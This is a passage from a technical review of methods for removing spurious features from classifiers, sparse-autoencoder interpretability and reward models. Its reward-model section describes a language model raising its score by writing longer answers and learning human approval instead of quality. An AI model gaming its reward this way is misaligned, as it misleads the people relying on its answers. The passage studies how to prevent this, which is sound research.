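Even with enough examples, rebalancing can fail. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) varied how the data were generated to identify when rebalancing works. In the simplest case, they added red or blue noise to images of digits, with the colour correlated with the label. Rebalancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%, and the colour was no longer readable from the representation. Their network had only one task, whereas Müller and Berens's encoder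 also had to predict the spurious feature. This may be why rebalancing left so much of the spurious feature in the task part of Müller and Berens's representation.

In another case, the noise was one colour if either the label or the spurious factor was 1, and the other colour if both were 0. Making all four combinations of label and factor equally common does not stop the colour from predicting the label. The second colour still occurs only when the label is 0, and when the first colour occurs, the label is twice as likely to be 1 as 0. The network scored 0% in its worst group, but a penalty on dependence within each label improved this markedly.

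Schrouff and colleagues also added a second spurious feature, a green cross whose position correlated with the label, but rebalanced the data only for the noise. Worst-group accuracy was 55.5%, and adding the penalty lowered it to chance, probably because the network came to rely on the cross alone. Müller and Berens also warn that suppressing one spurious feature can make a model rely on another.

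Rebalancing can even interfere with a penalty that would have worked by itself, as it did when Schrouff and colleagues predicted whether readers would find a review helpful. In this task the text influences the label, whereas in an X-ray the disease influences the image. Selecting reviews by both label and spurious feature makes text quality depend on the spurious feature, even if the two were independent before. A penalty against the spurious feature then removes useful information about the text. For such tasks, Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the penalty on the original data.

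### Swapping parts between examples

Oversampling also repeats the same few images, which the network can memorise. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, measured this effect on coloured digits by varying both the share of digits in the dataset that broke the colour correlation and how often those digits appeared in training batches.

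| Share of exceptions in the dataset | Share of exceptions in each batch | Accuracy on unbiased test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% |
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% |

Seeing many different exceptions occasionally worked better than seeing a few of them constantly. Lee and colleagues therefore created new exceptions inside the latent representation, by combining the shape part of one image with the colour part of another:

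1. Train two encoders, one for the core feature and one for the spurious feature, each with its own classifier for the same label.
2. Train the spurious classifier with a loss that favours examples it already finds easy, so that it settles on the spurious feature.
3. Give each example the weight W = CE_spurious / (CE_core + CE_spurious) when training the core classifier. If the spurious classifier has a loss of 3 on an exception and the core classifier has a loss of 1, the weight is 0.75.
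4. Once the parts are reasonably separate, shuffle the spurious parts between images and train on the new combinations as well.

The method needs no labels for the spurious feature, but it assumes that this feature is easier to learn than the core feature. When 1% of the images were exceptions, accuracy on coloured digits rose from 52.1% with ordinary training to 74.0% with the two encoders, and to 81.7% when swapping was added later in training. Swapping from the start gave 72.3%, less than with no swapping, because the two parts still mixed shape and colour early in training.

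The final separation was imperfect, as the core classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.1% to 71.4% when the colour part came from a different image. ReBias, an older method designed for colour and texture, did better on these digits (87.4%). On photographs of faces, with age as the task and gender as the spurious feature, Lee and colleagues' method scored 63.9% on the exceptions, compared with 59.5% for ReBias and 56.9% for ordinary training.

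### Keeping features apart by location

Another approach starts from a trained classifier and uses the fact that core and spurious features often occupy different places in an image. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, examined networks trained on pictures with a digit next to a photograph, where the photograph determined the class. In the last convolutional layer, a single channel often responded to both the digit and the photograph, but at different positions. The network then averaged each channel over all positions, mixing the two responses into one number. Last-layer retraining uses these averages, so it can only keep or discard the two responses together.

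Deep Attention Reweighting replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

h_j = Σ_p a_jp A_jp

A_jp is the response of channel j at position p, and a_jp is a weight that a small attention module computes for each image. Chew and Wang freeze the earlier layers and train only this module and the final classifier on a small balanced dataset.

To measure the effect, they replaced either the photograph or the digit with one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change with ordinary training, 81.6% after last-layer retraining and 95.2% with the new method. A network trained on images whose digits did not predict the class reached 95.6%, so the new method removed nearly all the excess reliance on the digit.

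The gains in accuracy were smaller. On images that broke the correlation, the new method beat last-layer retraining on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On Waterbirds it scored 74.6%, compared with 73.3% for last-layer retraining and 76.7% for Group DRO. On coloured digits, where shape and colour occupy the same pixels, it did no better than last-layer retraining.

### Correlations that rebalancing cannot see

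Combining rebalancing with a dependence penalty can still fail under the hidden correlations that Hu and Chen study. For example, if half the even digits are red 8s and half are green 2s, and the odd digits are also half red and half green, then colour and label are already uncorrelated and rebalancing changes nothing. But the penalty still discourages the task part from distinguishing 8s from 2s.

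Hu and Chen tested three penalties on coloured digits, which also had an ordinary correlation between label and colour. Ordinary training scored 79.2%, compared with 57.3% for an MMD penalty, 58.3% for adversarial training and 56.9% for a mutual-information penalty. Hu and Chen did not combine these penalties with rebalancing, so the ordinary correlation probably accounts for some of the drop.

The learned weights in CoDID limit the damage from clustering errors. Suppose a cluster wrongly mixes 8s and 2s in equal numbers, and three quarters of the 8s are red but only a quarter of the 2s, with the rest green. Shuffling makes each of the four combinations of digit and colour 25% of the pairs, whereas red 8s and green 2s each make up 37.5% of the real images. If training forces the two distributions to match, the encoder has to make the digits harder to tell apart. Weighting the shuffled pairs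 by 1.5 for the common combinations and 0.5 for the rare ones restores the true proportions, so the encoder can keep the digits distinct.

The older penalties worked better on data with natural correlations. On recordings of machine faults under new operating conditions, ordinary training reached 72.7% accuracy, adversarial training 74.0%, the MMD penalty 78.2% and CoDID 90.7%.

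## Removing spurious features from language models and reward models

Splitting a classifier's representation into two parts requires someone to name and label the core and spurious features. This is harder with text, because a language model processing a biography may rely on the person's profession, gender or nationality, or on the text's tone or punctuation habits. Some researchers therefore start by splitting the model's internal state into thousands of small components without using labels. A person then examines the components that affect the output and decides which ones the model should not use.

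### Sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer it represents each token by a list of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version as

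h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |h_i|

Here x is the activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is a latent, and each latent's direction is a column of W_D with a fixed length. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most latents to zero. An SAE may have 65,000 latents, of which typically 20 to 200 are active on a given token. To find out what a latent stands for, people read the passages that activate it most strongly.

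This training uses no labels. In an SAE, the penalty that encourages few active latents is what favours one set of directions over its rotations. Suppose two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions of length 1. An input that contains only one of them adds 1 to the sum in the second term. If the dictionary were rotated by 45 degrees, the same input would activate two latents at about 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the original directions when the concepts mostly occur separately.

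Correlation is a problem for SAEs too, because an SAE trained on text in which two concepts usually occur together may give the pair its own latent. When both concepts are present, the sparsity penalty is 2 for two separate latents but only 1.41 for a single latent pointing halfway between them.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a related fault called feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so once a "pig" latent is active, a "mammal" latent adds little. Training can lower the sparsity penalty by making the "mammal" latent respond to every mammal except pigs. Similarly, a latent that seems to detect words starting with S may respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no obvious reason. Deleting that latent to remove the concept would leave the missed cases untouched.

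### SHIFT: a person reads the latents

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to correct a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The researchers built the linear classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained SAEs on several parts of every layer.

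Their procedure, SHIFT, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss m would change if each latent were zero. The exact answer requires a separate run of the model for every latent, so SHIFT approximates it by −h_i × ∂m/∂h_i, with the gradient averaged over ten points between zero and the latent's actual value.
2. Keep the latents with the largest effects. There were 67.
3. Have a person inspect each one, using the passages that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most when it is removed. The person decides whether it is relevant to the profession.
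4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero for every input. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still at zero.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy is the classifier's accuracy when its output is scored against the person's gender instead of their profession, so the ideal is 50%, which is chance.

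| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly classified biographies by gender. After SHIFT and retraining, it performed about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its training set contained no labelled biographies of male nurses or female professors. Retraining could easily have restored its reliance on gender, since gender still predicted every training label, but apparently too little gender information remained for the classifier to use.

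Some of the information missing from the biased training set came from Pythia, which had been trained on general text in which some women are professors. The rest came from the person, who gave 67 verdicts, far fewer than counterfactual knowledge distillation requires.

The latents were evidently well chosen. When Marks and colleagues instead used gender labels from the balanced set to pick the 55 latents that mattered most for gender, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. Removing 55 neurons chosen with the same labels gave a profession accuracy of 75.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 41.5%.

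Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the spurious feature beforehand. Their experiment is weak evidence of this, because the people judging the latents had built the biased dataset and knew that gender was the problem. Gender is also easy to recognise from a list of words. The SAEs left 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a spurious feature in that remainder would not have appeared among the latents. The main result also comes from one pair of professions and a very small model.

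### An automatic version of the test

A person can't read latents for hundreds of SAEs, so Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark called spurious correlation removal. It uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious feature, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with the reviewer's sentiment as the spurious feature. For each pair:

1. Train a linear classifier on data in which the label and the spurious feature always coincide.
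2. Train another classifier to predict the spurious feature, and use it to find the n latents that contribute most to that prediction.
3. Set those latents to zero and measure the first classifier's accuracy on balanced data.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves:

S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_balanced − A_before)

A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended task. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

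The automatic test usually gives much lower scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested one widely used SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B language model and measured an average score of 0.17 with ten latents removed and 0.35 with 500 removed. The comparison with SHIFT is rough because SHIFT removed latents from several parts of a different model, and a person chose them. Still, removing one layer's ten latents most associated with a concept clearly does not always remove the concept.

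Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of detail, did best on this test. Most of the others scored lower when they had more latents, probably because a larger dictionary splits a concept into narrower ones, so any fixed number of latents covers less of it. The Matryoshka design's advantage disappeared on the smaller model Pythia-160M.

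These rankings now look doubtful. Chanin, who had worked on the benchmark, audited it in May 2026. With 500 latents removed, scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. With ten removed, scores still fell for two of four SAEs. Rerunning the test on the same SAE with a different random seed also changed the score, so two single runs with 500 latents removed had to differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be meaningful.

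The audit also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions to measure how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered those directions. The correlation between recovery and the removal score was 0.65 with ten latents removed but −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the known directions. Even with ten latents removed, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

One possible reason is that a perfect SAE may need only one latent for the spurious feature. A test that always removes ten latents would then delete nine others, some of which the task may need. Whatever the cause, Chanin recommends that people stop using the test. The Matryoshka design also led on other measures, so its advantage does not depend only on this test. The audit does not affect the SHIFT results, because those are accuracies measured directly on labelled groups.

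### Comparisons with plain probes

SAEs take a lot of computation to train, so they should do something that simpler tools can't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the latents that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128. The ordinary probes were logistic regression on the raw activations and four other standard methods.

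For each task, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes did not help with few examples or unbalanced classes either. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are noisy, so for that setting the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and again found no benefit.

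The results most relevant to Clever Hans behaviour come from eight tasks in which the test inputs differed from the training inputs. SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression on these tasks. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent did this with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. A person reading its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no reason to reject it.

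Kantamneni and colleagues then tried a form of SHIFT in which a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, and they dropped the least relevant. On two tasks, going from eight latents to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. A third task seemed to need all eight. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so the main problem was that the relevant latents themselves did not generalize to the shifted data, rather than that spurious ones were included.

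SAEs uncovered a spurious feature in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. But when the researchers ran the plain logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation, so inspecting its strongest responses would have revealed the same fault without an SAE.

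Similarly, a 2025 report by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Partly for this reason, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

Both comparisons test detection of a concept that already has labels, which favours probes. SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody has labelled the spurious feature. A plain probe gives one direction that may combine several cues, while an SAE can show them separately, which makes it easier to keep one and drop another. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this theoretical advantage, though the punctuation example shows that it isn't always needed.

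### Do single neurons already carry single concepts?

Inspecting and removing a model's own neurons would not require training an SAE, but Marks and colleagues dropped their plan to run SHIFT on neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. They also found that fewer than 100 SAE latents explained most of the model's behaviour on a grammar task, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

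Several studies in 2026 were more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAEs do. This conflicts less with Marks and colleagues' result than it seems to, because they used "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, while the newer studies examine the hidden units of a model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately.

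In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for tangled neurons. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

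Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models. Many neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions turn out to have acquired them step by step. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The essay presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function and on how many weak activations are included.

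*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. In one model, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the selected parts of each layer raised the loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), allowed the same increase in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, and the number matters more than the share to someone who has to read them.

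In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

A neuron that contributes only one concept at a time can still contribute different concepts on different inputs, which makes it harder to remove just one of them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It passes the test because it contributes one concept each time, but setting it to zero for every input, as SHIFT does with latents, would affect both facts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent something related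 to the fact. Someone could therefore understand what these neurons represent and still have trouble removing the fact cleanly.

A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons in practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. Neurons also helped to show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide that knowledge instead of removing it. Methods for removing a spurious feature could also hide it instead.

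These results make it worth repeating the profession experiment with MLP neurons in a modern model. High readability alone would not guarantee that SHIFT works, because the concept must also be confined to a limited set of units that do little else.

### Length and quality in reward models

In all the methods so far, human feedback corrects the spurious feature. In a reward model, it can be the source. A reward model scores a language model's answers. It learns from pairs of answers in which people have chosen the better one, usually by minimising

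−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score highly.

If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. More feedback from the same people would make this estimate more precise, but wouldn't remove the preference for length. The difference is small, but a language model can increase its score on every question by writing more. Clever Hans learned in a similar way, because his teacher wasn't rewarding what he thought he was.

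*ODIN* (2024) addresses this problem by separating quality from length inside the reward model. The model has two output heads, which give each answer a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L. A loss for such a model can take the form

L = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ(|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length))

with r = r_Q + r_L. The first term fits people's choices with the sum of both scores. The second pushes everything related to length into r_L and out of r_Q. Reinforcement learning then uses only r_Q. This is the same idea as splitting an image classifier's representation, but the labels for the spurious feature cost nothing, because a program can count words.

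*ODIN* compared methods by the score they reached at a given length, since a method could otherwise look better just by producing longer answers. The alternatives to its method included limiting the size of the reward and subtracting a penalty for length, and their best results required tuning many settings together. Its method improved the trade-off between score and length with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. The paper did not test spurious features other than length.

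Removing all correlation with length discards some information about quality, because some long answers are better for being more complete. Suppose true quality and length have a correlation of 0.3, with both scaled to a variance of 1. The best quality score that is uncorrelated with length is then quality − 0.3 × length, which has a correlation of 0.95 with true quality. If quality and length correlate at 0.6, this falls to 0.8. Such a score is also biased against length, because it always ranks the shorter of two equally good answers higher.

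Funke and colleagues found this same conflict between unconditional independence and correlated factors. Applied here, their solution would require independence only among answers of equal quality. That needs a measure of quality that length has not influenced, and the problem exists because there is no such measure.

Later work has studied spurious features other than length. *The Devil Is in the Details*, for example, examines text cues in reward models that score answers about images. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used SAEs to identify undesirable features a preference model had learned.

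Length is an unusually easy case because people can measure it separately from quality. Marks and colleagues describe a harder one, in which a model learns from human feedback on easy tasks and then has to do tasks that people struggle to judge. In the training data, people may approve of exactly the answers that are good, which would leave no exceptions to rebalance and no way to label the difference. SHIFT was designed for such cases, but a person would have to recognise, from the passages that activate a latent, that it represents approval rather than quality. That is likely to be much harder than recognising gender in a biography.
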